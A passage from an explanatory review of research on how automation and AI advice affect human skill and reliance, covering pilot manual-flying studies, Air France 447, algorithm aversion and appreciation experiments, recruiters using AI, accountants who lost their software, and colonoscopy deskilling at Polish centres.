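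The pilots were good at noticing faults. All 16 remarked on the faulty altimeter, but five did not compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. The false airspeed was harder to diagnose because no instrument on board showed the right speed. Fifteen pilots eventually diagnosed the problem, but the same number had let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Half the group set it off no more than twice, and the other half set it off 4 to 13 times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling faults in their regular training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

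All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by beacon in their original training, and none had practised it recently, so skill decay is a more natural explanation for their errors than never having learned it. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no group that had kept navigating by hand, so some of the errors could date from the start of the pilots' careers.

Inattention is another possible explanation. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the navigation computer on and 5% with it off. Pilots whose attention wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots have stopped following the flight in their heads when the computer navigates, and that the skill has declined as a result. That would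 fit the idea that mental rehearsal protects cognitive skills. But with 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and a pilot who daydreams during a test may make mistakes without having lost any skill.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed as the aircraft cruised at about 35,000 feet. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

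The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, and the captain came back soon afterwards, but nobody carried out the stall recovery, which begins with lowering the nose. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing everyone on board.

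Surprise probably played a large part in the first seconds. The BEA concluded that the startled co-pilot's abrupt control movements helped destabilise the flight. The simulator studies mostly leave out surprise. Ebbatson, for example, told the pilots beforehand which systems would be unavailable, so even those who flew less well were ready to take over.

The crew also had misleading information. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measured airspeed rose and the warning started again, so the right action appeared to cause the problem. The flight director also disappeared and reappeared, at times with commands to raise the nose. Even a well-practised crew might have struggled, as 15 of Casner's 16 pilots set off a stall warning when their airspeed readings were false.

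The third factor was practice. Haslbeck and colleagues list the crash among accidents that exposed poor manual skills due to a lack of recent practice and training. More specifically, the BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Airline crews nearly always use the autopilot at that height, where an aircraft responds differently to the controls. The co-pilots had therefore had almost no chance to acquire the skill, so missed learning describes this part of the accident better than skill decay.

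The accident cannot show how much each factor contributed, or whether more practice would have saved the flight. Ebbatson describes another A330 crew that coped with a sudden failure in 2008, when a computer fault pushed the aircraft's nose sharply down during the cruise. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and Australian investigators praised their flying. But they faced a different fault and did not have to work out which of their speed readings to believe.

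### Guidance on manual flying

American rules already reflect the difference between physical and cognitive skills. Casner and colleagues note that pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly in clear weather without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments. These limits address time away from the cockpit, so they do little to protect the skills of an airline pilot who flies every week with the automation on.

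In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for instance when their workload is low, after finding an increase in manual handling errors. Its 2022 guidance on managing the flight path covers manual flying, monitoring and the use of automation together. Since 2019 FAA rules have also required simulator training in flying arrivals and departures by hand, recovering from stalls and handling the loss of reliable airspeed readings, which is how the Air France accident began.

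How pilots practise matters as well as how often. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot but left the flight director on, so they moved the controls themselves while following a computer's steering guidance. Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps instrument scanning sharp, and it gives pilots no practice in navigating or diagnosing faults. They recommend some flying without the flight director and more frequent practice of the cognitive tasks, for which an ordinary computer-based simulator may be enough. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation's work more actively, but are unsure whether people can keep that up with a system that rarely fails.

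For long-haul crews, Haslbeck and Hörmann propose extra training in manual skills or regular periods of short-haul flying, where pilots land more often. No trial has yet randomly assigned airline pilots to such a schedule and followed their skills over several years, so the right amount of practice is still a matter of judgement.

Practice on passenger flights also carries some risk. Many of the pilots Ebbatson interviewed said that switching the automation off raised their workload and might lead them to stray outside the permitted limits, but that their skills would fade if they left it on. Some may avoid hand-flying because of the risk, and so become less able to do it when they must. Ebbatson wanted airlines to discuss in training when pilots should switch the automation off, instead of leaving the decision to each pilot's appetite for risk.

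## How much weight people give to algorithmic recommendations

Many decision aids, unlike an autopilot, only make recommendations, which people are free to ignore. The harm such an aid can do, while it is present and after it is withdrawn, therefore depends partly on how heavily people rely on it. Psychologists measure this reliance with an experiment called the *judge-advisor system*.

### Measuring the weight of advice

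The participant, or "judge", first makes an estimate alone. The judge then sees advice from a person or an algorithm and gives a final estimate, often with a bonus for accuracy. The *weight of advice* is how far the judge moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial).

Leffrang (2025), in *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, gives the example of someone who first estimates 40, receives advice of 50 and settles on 42. The weight is (42 − 40) ÷ (50 − 40) = 0.2, so this person moved a fifth of the way toward the advice. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

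Whether 0.2 is too low depends on how good the advice is. If it comes from one other person chosen at random, the judge should generally average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. But *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards the advice. If the right answer in the example is 48, the judge who stops at 42 is wrong by 6, while one who averages the estimates to 45 is wrong by 3.

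The formula fails when the advice matches the first estimate, because it divides by zero. It also doesn't suit yes-or-no questions, where people can't move partway toward the advice. For those questions, researchers look at whether people switch answers, and some also ask how confident people are before and after the advice, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

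*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced it to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first went through 15 practice forecasts in which they saw the results of a statistical model, their own results or both, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for the next ten students would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

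People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though its forecasts were more accurate than the human's. Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90–97% larger in another task about airline passengers. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

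Logg and her colleagues found an apparently opposite effect, which they call *algorithm appreciation*. They gave everyone identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and received advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

| Task | Weight of advice "from an algorithm" | Weight of advice "from people" |
|---|---|---|
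| Guess a person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast the chart positions of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

The two findings can both be true, because participants in the advice experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst's studies, people who had not seen the model's results either preferred the model to human judgement or were indifferent.

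Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgement. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found aversion to algorithms when the human forecaster was a stranger.

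People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates. Participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted the advice completely, but they gave it an average weight of only 0.34.

Experts relied on advice even less. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who received the same algorithmic advice. But they were seeing this algorithm's advice for the first time, so we can infer little from their resistance about professionals who have used an aid for years.

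### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Two large meta-analyses published in 2025 suggest that neither aversion nor appreciation is the general rule. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. This aversion varied with the setting, was changing quickly and often resulted from how researchers had studied it. The other analysis covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for a personal approach.

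Newer experiments also suggest that people don't always abandon an algorithm after it errs. In one by Leffrang, 87 people who made repeated forecasts with algorithmic advice showed no immediate aversion after bad advice and relied on the algorithm more over time. The sample was too small to rule out a modest reaction, but the task may also explain why the result differs from Dietvorst's. Dietvorst's participants had to commit to one forecaster for all the forecasts that counted, while Leffrang's could adjust their reliance each time. In another experiment by Leffrang, with 542 people doing a programming task, those who knew more about AI were less likely to follow its advice, especially when the advice was bad.

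People's opinion of advice can also differ from how they use it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who discussed the decision with a chatbot rated their adviser as more trustworthy and convincing than those who discussed it with another person did. Yet donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to a chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

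This does not prove that people ignored the chatbot. When advisers named a sum, the chatbot suggested about £37 and humans about £36. The chatbot also endorsed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People can follow advice they already agree with without changing their decision, so their decisions don't show how much weight they gave it.

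### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Employers often want staff to use an AI's advice but stay alert enough to overrule it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop checking it. Invented numbers can illustrate his mathematical model. Suppose a recruiter gets 1 point for a correct decision and loses 0.2 points for the effort of checking a résumé carefully, which always reveals the right answer. If the AI's advice is 70% likely to be right, accepting it unchecked is worth 0.7 points on average and checking is worth 0.8, so the recruiter checks. If the advice is 90% likely to be right, accepting it is worth 0.9, so the recruiter stops checking and one in ten of these decisions is wrong.

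To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken an international skills test, so he could check the recruiters' decisions against the test scores. He randomly assigned recruiters either no AI or one that was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Everyone judged the first four résumés without AI and the next eight with the AI they had been assigned, if any. They received feedback after each of these 12 decisions. The main results come from the last 32 résumés and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

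| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

(The figures for the AI groups are adjusted for differences between recruiters.)

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each résumé than those with no AI, but they did not open significantly more of its sections, so the main evidence of extra effort is the time they spent. They made slightly more correct decisions than recruiters with the 85% AI, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Their advantage was clearer, though still borderline, on a ten-point score that also took account of recruiters' confidence (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

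Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each résumé as those with no AI. The weaker AI therefore seems to have made people more careful, rather than the better AI making them inattentive, as the paper's title suggests.

Collins (2024) objects in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters should have followed the AI more. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time, because they overruled it too often or in the wrong cases. Even recruiters who knew their AI was almost never wrong rejected its advice on about 15% of résumés.

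Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Besides giving different percentages, the recruiters' instructions described the company as "very pleased" with the results of one AI and only "pleased" with those of the other. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

His main objection is convincing for this task. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes an effort always finds the right answer, but the unaided recruiters were right only 72% of the time, less often than either imperfect AI. Closer attention helps only if people can recognise the AI's mistakes. An employer might still want alert recruiters to judge things the AI has no information about, but Dell'Acqua told the recruiters to consider only mathematical ability.

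### Appropriate reliance and misleading advice

More reliance helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong, so a single average weight can hide good or bad judgement about when to follow it. Researchers therefore use two measures of *appropriate reliance*:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
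- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

Ideally, a person's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 1. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

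Shaoshan Liu's *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) applied these measures to existing data as part of a "stress test" of how people cope with wrong AI advice. In one dataset, 244 non-experts made judgements about art. In another, 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged medical cases. Each person made 24 judgements, and the AI was wrong on five.

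| Measure | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before misleading advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Correct after misleading advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.67 | 0.85 |

In the art task, people were right about half the time before they saw the misleading advice and kept about two-thirds of those right answers, so roughly 34% of their final answers were right. The right answers they gave up became errors of commission. The professionals kept more of their right answers, but they also accepted only a tenth of the corrections that would have helped them. The tasks and the participants both differed, so the comparison cannot show that expertise protects people from bad advice.

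In the art task, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Much of their apparent resilience may have been a general reluctance to change their minds. An interface that merely discouraged people from using the AI could therefore score well if it were tested only with misleading advice.

Interpreting people's final answers requires knowing their answers from before they saw the advice. Otherwise, researchers might blame the AI for errors that people would have made anyway. In a trip-planning dataset with 258 people, the share of correct final answers on misleading cases ranged from 21% to 72% across the experimental conditions, but most of that variation existed before people saw the advice. Average accuracy barely changed, from 47.3% before the advice to 45.7% after it.

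### Why heavy reliance is not proof of lost skill

Dell'Acqua's experiment could not show whether using AI made recruiters' own judgement worse, because the recruiters in the AI groups worked without it only on the first four résumés and nobody tested them unaided afterwards. Collins quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that nevertheless says recruiters with high-quality AI became "less skilled in their own judgment".

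A chess dataset in the stress test illustrates the difference between making poor decisions with advice and losing skill. In each of 30 trials, participants chose a move, saw the AI's advice and then made a final choice. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth trial. Their final choices were correct 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. But Liu found no comparable decline in the choices they made before seeing the advice, relative to a group whose AI had improved instead (p = 0.67). The participants were mostly following bad advice, although their final choices alone would have suggested that they had become much worse at chess.

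A high weight of advice is just as ambiguous. Two people who both start with an estimate of 40 have performed equally well unaided, even if one moves to 42 and the other to 50 after seeing the advice. The second person may be capable and have good reason to trust the advice. Heavy reliance could still damage skill over time if people stop thinking a problem through before they accept an answer, but that is a separate claim that their first estimates would get worse.

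To test it, researchers would need to track those estimates over months and compare them with estimates from a control group that never had assistance. They should also include questions for which people know no advice is coming, because someone who expects help may put less effort into a first estimate.

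## Business software and predictive advice withdrawn from their users

Companies seldom take away software that works, so they seldom find out what their staff can do without it. One Finnish firm found out after 2015, when its managers replaced two accounting systems with one to simplify its IT. Its accountants, whose forgotten skills Lenharo mentions, lost a program that had done some of their hardest work. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), gave the first account of what followed, and their *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) gave a fuller one.

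### Accountants without their software

The program managed *fixed assets*, which are the buildings, vehicles, machinery and computers that a business keeps for years. Accountants spread the price of such an asset over several years as *depreciation*. In Finland a business may depreciate an asset by one amount in its own accounts and by another for tax, and somebody has to keep track of the difference. Suppose a client writes off €2,000 of a machine's price each year in its accounts but only €1,500 for tax. After four years the two records differ by €2,000, and if nobody has recorded the difference each year, its source is hard to find.

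Accountants entered the price and the depreciation method into the program, which calculated both sets of figures, recorded the differences and filled in the tax form. The new system did none of this, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Several times they found that they did not know how to calculate or report depreciation by hand.

They also no longer knew everything the job involved. The old program had recorded the differences between accounts and tax automatically, and after the change nobody recorded them. While planning the new system, people had discussed this function as a "luxury feature" and decided to leave it out. The mistake emerged when the tax office and clients asked why balance sheets did not match. According to the 2018 account, the differences had gone unrecorded for two years, although one accountant remembered noticing after one. Consultants from the old program's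 maker had to reconstruct the missing figures.

The head of the unit, who was very skilled at this work, was surprised by how little her staff knew. When she asked where some numbers in a tax report came from, an accountant would answer that they came from the program's report.

### How the loss stayed hidden

For years, neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about the program's reports. The program's maker updated it whenever tax law changed, so the accountants paid little attention in training sessions about the new rules. When the tax office asked about an unusual item, they could copy the program's explanation into their reply. They rarely opened the help function that showed the logic of its calculations, and one accountant said, "you don't really need to know that much yourself".

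The managers had asked one accountant to follow changes in the rules and teach the others. They did not test what the others had learned or make them attend outside courses. The accountant therefore held much of the knowledge, and left soon after the company decided to drop the program.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two vicious circles. In the first, the program makes the work easier, so people no longer follow what it does, keep up with the rules or check the results. Their skills fade, which makes the manual task harder and the program more attractive. In the second, managers see good results and have no reason to spend money on maintaining skills. Automation complacency and skill decay are rival explanations for a poor decision in a short laboratory experiment, but over several years in an office, complacency can cause skill decay.

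### What a single case can show

The case includes both skill decay and missed learning. One accountant with long experience of fixed assets no longer felt sure how to do the task. A colleague had not managed fixed assets before the program was introduced, so she had no manual skill to lose. The 2018 account and Lenharo's article both give the period of use as more than a decade. The 2023 account gives it as seven years, from 2008 to 2015, and is probably more reliable because it is based on more interviews.

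Those 25 interviews were with 16 people, only four of whom had lost skills themselves. Nobody had measured the accountants' skills before the program arrived or while they used it, and people who look back after a disruption may misjudge how much they once knew. The researchers had come to study automation in general and discovered the problem by chance, so they did not choose the firm for its failure. Still, one firm can show that such a loss is possible and how it may come about, but not how common it is. In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues proposed comparing firms that had stopped using a program with similar firms that had kept it.

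Lost skill also does not explain all of the disruption. Even competent accountants would have needed more time with spreadsheets, and the colleague responsible for everyone's knowledge had gone. The unrecorded differences are the best evidence of lost or missing knowledge, because a competent accountant would have known that somebody had to record them.

Decision anxiety is harder to identify, because interviews cannot easily separate the fear of deciding alone from the strain of having too much to do. The accountants thought they were likely to make mistakes, and their team leader recalled "really excruciating times", but their workload had also jumped. One accountant who had mostly done ordinary bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

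To rebuild their skills, the accountants studied tax law, worked out the old program's logic from its past reports, and solved example cases together. Managers also made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. It is debatable whether firms should pay to maintain such skills, since manual fixed-asset work is slow and profit margins in outsourced accounting are thin. But accountants remain legally responsible for their clients' tax reports, and it is hard for them to check the figures without understanding them.

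### Earlier studies of audit software

In 1998 Arnold and Sutton proposed that long use of an intelligent decision aid slows the growth of its users' knowledge. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) review later research in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*. Dowling and colleagues found in 2008 that long-term use of audit support software reduced auditors' knowledge of facts and rules. In a qualitative study four years later, Axelsen found that auditors had also lost practical know-how.

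Other results conflict with these. Sayed (2006) studied company-wide planning software in Egypt and found no deskilling, because employees saw their own knowledge as essential to making the system work. Orellana (2015) found that workers came to know less about the task but more about the system, and described this as reskilling. Knowing the system may make up for knowing less about the task while the system is running, but it is worth much less once the company has withdrawn the system.

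Reviewers disagree about what some of the studies found. In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cited work by McCall and colleagues on a knowledge-management system as a sign that deskilling can begin quickly. But Bauer and colleagues report that the same system improved performance without impeding the learning of facts, although its users learned different things.

### An investment puzzle with a disappearing aid

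The auditors in the studies by Dowling and Axelsen already knew their work, whereas Bauer and colleagues recruited people who were new to the task. They were interested in predictive aids, which companies may have to withdraw more often than older software because a model trained on past data becomes unreliable when conditions change. Staff must then decide alone until the company has enough new data to retrain the model.

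291 people in Britain played 12 investment games online in October 2021, with five decisions in each game. Each decision was a choice between a bond, which always paid 2 units, and a stock, which paid either 4 units or nothing. At the start of each game, a virtual coin flip put the stock in a good or a bad state. The stock paid 4 units 70% of the time in the good state and 30% of the time in the bad one. Players learned the state only after each game.

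Before each decision, players saw forecasts from four fictional experts. How often each expert was right depended on the hidden state.

| Expert | Right in the good state | Right in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 38% | 65% |
| 4 | 65% | 38% |

A player therefore had to work out whom to believe and when. An expert who is right only 38% of the time is still informative, because the opposite of the forecast is more likely to be true. Players saw the result after every decision and could look back over earlier results in the same game. The instructions said that the pattern would never change and that understanding it would increase players' earnings.

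A randomly chosen 149 of the players also saw a prediction from a *random forest*, a model that takes the majority vote of many simple decision trees. They knew it had been right more than 85% of the time in tests. The other 142 players, the control group, never had the model's help. After six games, the aided players read in the instructions for the second half that they would no longer see the model's predictions. They had known there would be a second half, but not that they would lose the aid.

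A choice counted as correct if the player picked the stock when it paid 4 units and the bond when the stock paid nothing.

| Group | Games 1–6 | Games 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Aided in the first half only | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never-assisted | 60.2% | 65.1% |

These percentages come from the 2022 working paper. The online appendix to the journal version, *The Dependency Dilemma* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2026), lists the same number of decisions in each group as the working paper. It also lists 678 wrong predictions out of 4,470, which matches the working paper's 84.8% accuracy.

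### Why the gap is mainly missed learning

The aided group's score fell by 9.8 points when the aid was withdrawn, but none of the participants had seen the puzzle before, so they had no long-established skill to lose. The control group improved by 4.9 points from the first half to the second, while the aided group finished only 1.7 points above the control group's first-half average.

Even that average includes some learning, since the controls were improving throughout the early games. Their score in the very first game, 55.6%, is a better estimate of where everyone began, because chance decided who received the aid. In game 7, the first without the aid, the controls scored 66.1% and the aided group 61.3%. The difference in learning is therefore

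(66.1 − 55.6) − (61.3 − 55.6) = 10.5 − 5.7 = 4.8 points.

By these figures, the aided group learned only about half as much as the controls. The estimate is rough because each player made only five decisions per game.

How people used the aid helps to explain this. As the first half went on, they overruled the model less often, apparently even when it was wrong, which suggests they were not getting better at recognising its mistakes. Yet they would have scored 84.8% if they had always followed it. Judged by the weight of advice, they relied on the model too little, even though relying on it seems to have kept them from learning the pattern.

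The 3.2-point gap in the second half is less certain than its reported significance (p < 0.01) suggests. Bauer and colleagues' test appears to treat all 8,730 decisions in that half as independent, although each player made 30 of them. A player who has understood the pattern will tend to do well on most of the 30, so the real margin of error is wider.

The gap was largest in the first two games after the aid was withdrawn, at about 5 points, and had shrunk to roughly 1 point by the last game. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the aided group caught up once they had to study the experts' forecasts for themselves, but they found no reliable upward trend in that group's scores during the second half. The disruption of losing the aid may also explain some of the early gap.

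Over all 12 games, the aided group still made more correct choices, 66.8% against 62.7%. The value of such an aid therefore depends partly on how long people must later work without it. The experiment may also understate how hard a real withdrawal would be, because the pattern stayed the same. If a company withdraws a model because conditions have changed, what experienced staff have learned may also be out of date.

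### An early mistake by the aid

Bauer and colleagues also examined what they call "blind" trust. For 12.1% of the aided players, the model's first prediction happened to be wrong. These players later saw about as many errors as the others but overruled the model more often (in 25.9% of decisions, compared with 20.4%). This fits the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people trust an algorithm less after seeing it err.

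In the first half, players who had seen the early mistake scored 69.2% and the other aided players scored 72.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. After the aid was withdrawn, those who had seen the mistake scored 65.4%, about the same as the controls, while the others scored 61.4%. A little early distrust may therefore have led players to study the experts' forecasts without lowering their scores much.

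Chance decided who saw the early error, so this is better evidence than a comparison of trusting and sceptical people. But 12.1% of 149 is only 18 people, and a few unusually good players among them could have produced the 4-point difference. Bauer and colleagues report the difference as significant at p < 0.08, a lenient threshold, and again seem to count each decision separately. They suggest companies remind staff that predictive aids make mistakes, but the experiment did not test reminders, and reading a warning may affect people less than losing money on a bad prediction.

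### Chess moves after a recommendation

Some aids give advice only at critical moments, so their users must carry on alone after each recommendation. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested such advice on about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. They describe the experiment in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, an article for the business school INSEAD. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them when a moment was critical, but they had to find the move themselves. They played the remaining games without help.

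Players who received a recommended move made a better choice at that moment, but on the moves that followed they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Marking the moment as critical improved the immediate choice by less but led to stronger play afterwards. Both kinds of help were still better than none, so the later mistakes did not cancel out the benefit of the recommendations. For expert players, marking the moment gave over 70% of the benefit of recommending a move. Weaker players gained less from it, presumably because knowing that a position is critical does not help much if you can't find the right move.

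Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes mainly to a lack of thought. To find a strong move unaided, a player must consider how the opponent might reply and what to do next. A player who copies a recommended move reaches the next position without having considered either. One participant said, "I got lazy", and described trusting the recommendations without calculating. The problem resembles the low awareness that Endsley and Kiris saw in people who had to take over from an expert system.

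The positions themselves may also have been harder. A chess program chooses the move that is best if every later move is also the best one. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Move A has an expected score of 0.9 with perfect play afterwards, but 0.5 if a particular club player has to continue alone. Move B has an expected score of 0.7 with perfect play and 0.6 if the club player continues alone. The program recommends A, although this player would do better alone after B.

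Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, turned this idea into a method for giving advice. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given strength would move and how their games would end. The model could then select the move with the best expected result for that kind of player:

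best move for this player = the move with the highest expected score if the player continues at their usual level.

In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, help chosen in this way significantly improved the results of weaker and mid-level players, and it worked as well for strong players as help from a leading chess program. This supports the idea that an excellent move can leave a person in a position they cannot handle, but it does not establish that such positions caused the mistakes in the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues.

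The better play after marked moments fits the first explanation, because those players had to think for themselves. But they may also have picked easier moves than the AI would have recommended, which fits the second. To separate the two, researchers could give everyone the same recommended move and ask half to work out the likely replies before playing it. If that half made fewer mistakes afterwards, lack of thought would be at least part of the cause.

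Neither explanation requires a loss of chess skill, since the mistakes came within a few moves of the advice. Poulidis and colleagues warn that a loan officer who keeps following recommendations may eventually struggle to judge applications alone. They did not follow players for long enough to test that. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* considers a related question, whether help on request slows learning.

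## Colonoscopy with and without AI since 2021

The investment and chess players had used their aids only briefly. Doctors who search the bowel for growths have used AI for months or years, and some hospitals turn it on for certain patients and off for others. Researchers can therefore check how well experienced professionals examine real patients without AI after using it for a long time.

### How the software works and what doctors count

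In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining for growths called polyps, mainly while drawing the tube back out. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can usually remove these during the procedure.

Detection software analyses the same video that the doctor watches. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes how the camera's image passes to a device whose neural network recognises the shape and structure of polyps. When the network detects something suspicious, a green box appears around it on the screen. The doctor then decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it.

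Doctors miss about 26% of adenomas in a single examination. AI software can point out adenomas that the doctor has overlooked on the screen. The doctor still has to expose the whole lining, because the software cannot detect an adenoma hidden from the camera behind a fold. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them momentary.

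The usual measure of a doctor's performance is

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies.

A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients has an adenoma detection rate of 30%, however many adenomas each of those patients had. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%, and recent evidence supports 35% or more. The rate matters because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy, or to die of it.

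*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises 44 randomised trials with over 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. But no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) think a doctor's detection rate probably reflects how carefully they inspect the lining. If they are right, software that adds mostly tiny adenomas could raise the rate without preventing many cancers. By the same reasoning, a fall in a doctor's unaided rate would be worrying, because it could mean less careful inspection.

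### The fall at four Polish centres

Four Polish centres introduced detection software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, which switched it on automatically on some days and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from the roughly three months before the software arrived with unaided ones from the roughly three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

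Unaided adenoma detection fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If poorer searching explains the whole drop, about six more patients in every hundred had adenomas that nobody found.

Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and sex, and obtained an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). The odds are the number of examinations with an adenoma divided by the number without, so before AI they were 226 ÷ 569 = 0.40. Multiplying by 0.69 gives 0.27, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 21.5%, so adjustment made the fall slightly larger.

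Doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per examination, and they found six cancers before and eight after. The adenomas they missed may mostly have been less dangerous, but there were too few cases to establish that.

The fall also varied greatly between centres.

| Centre | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection after AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
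| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

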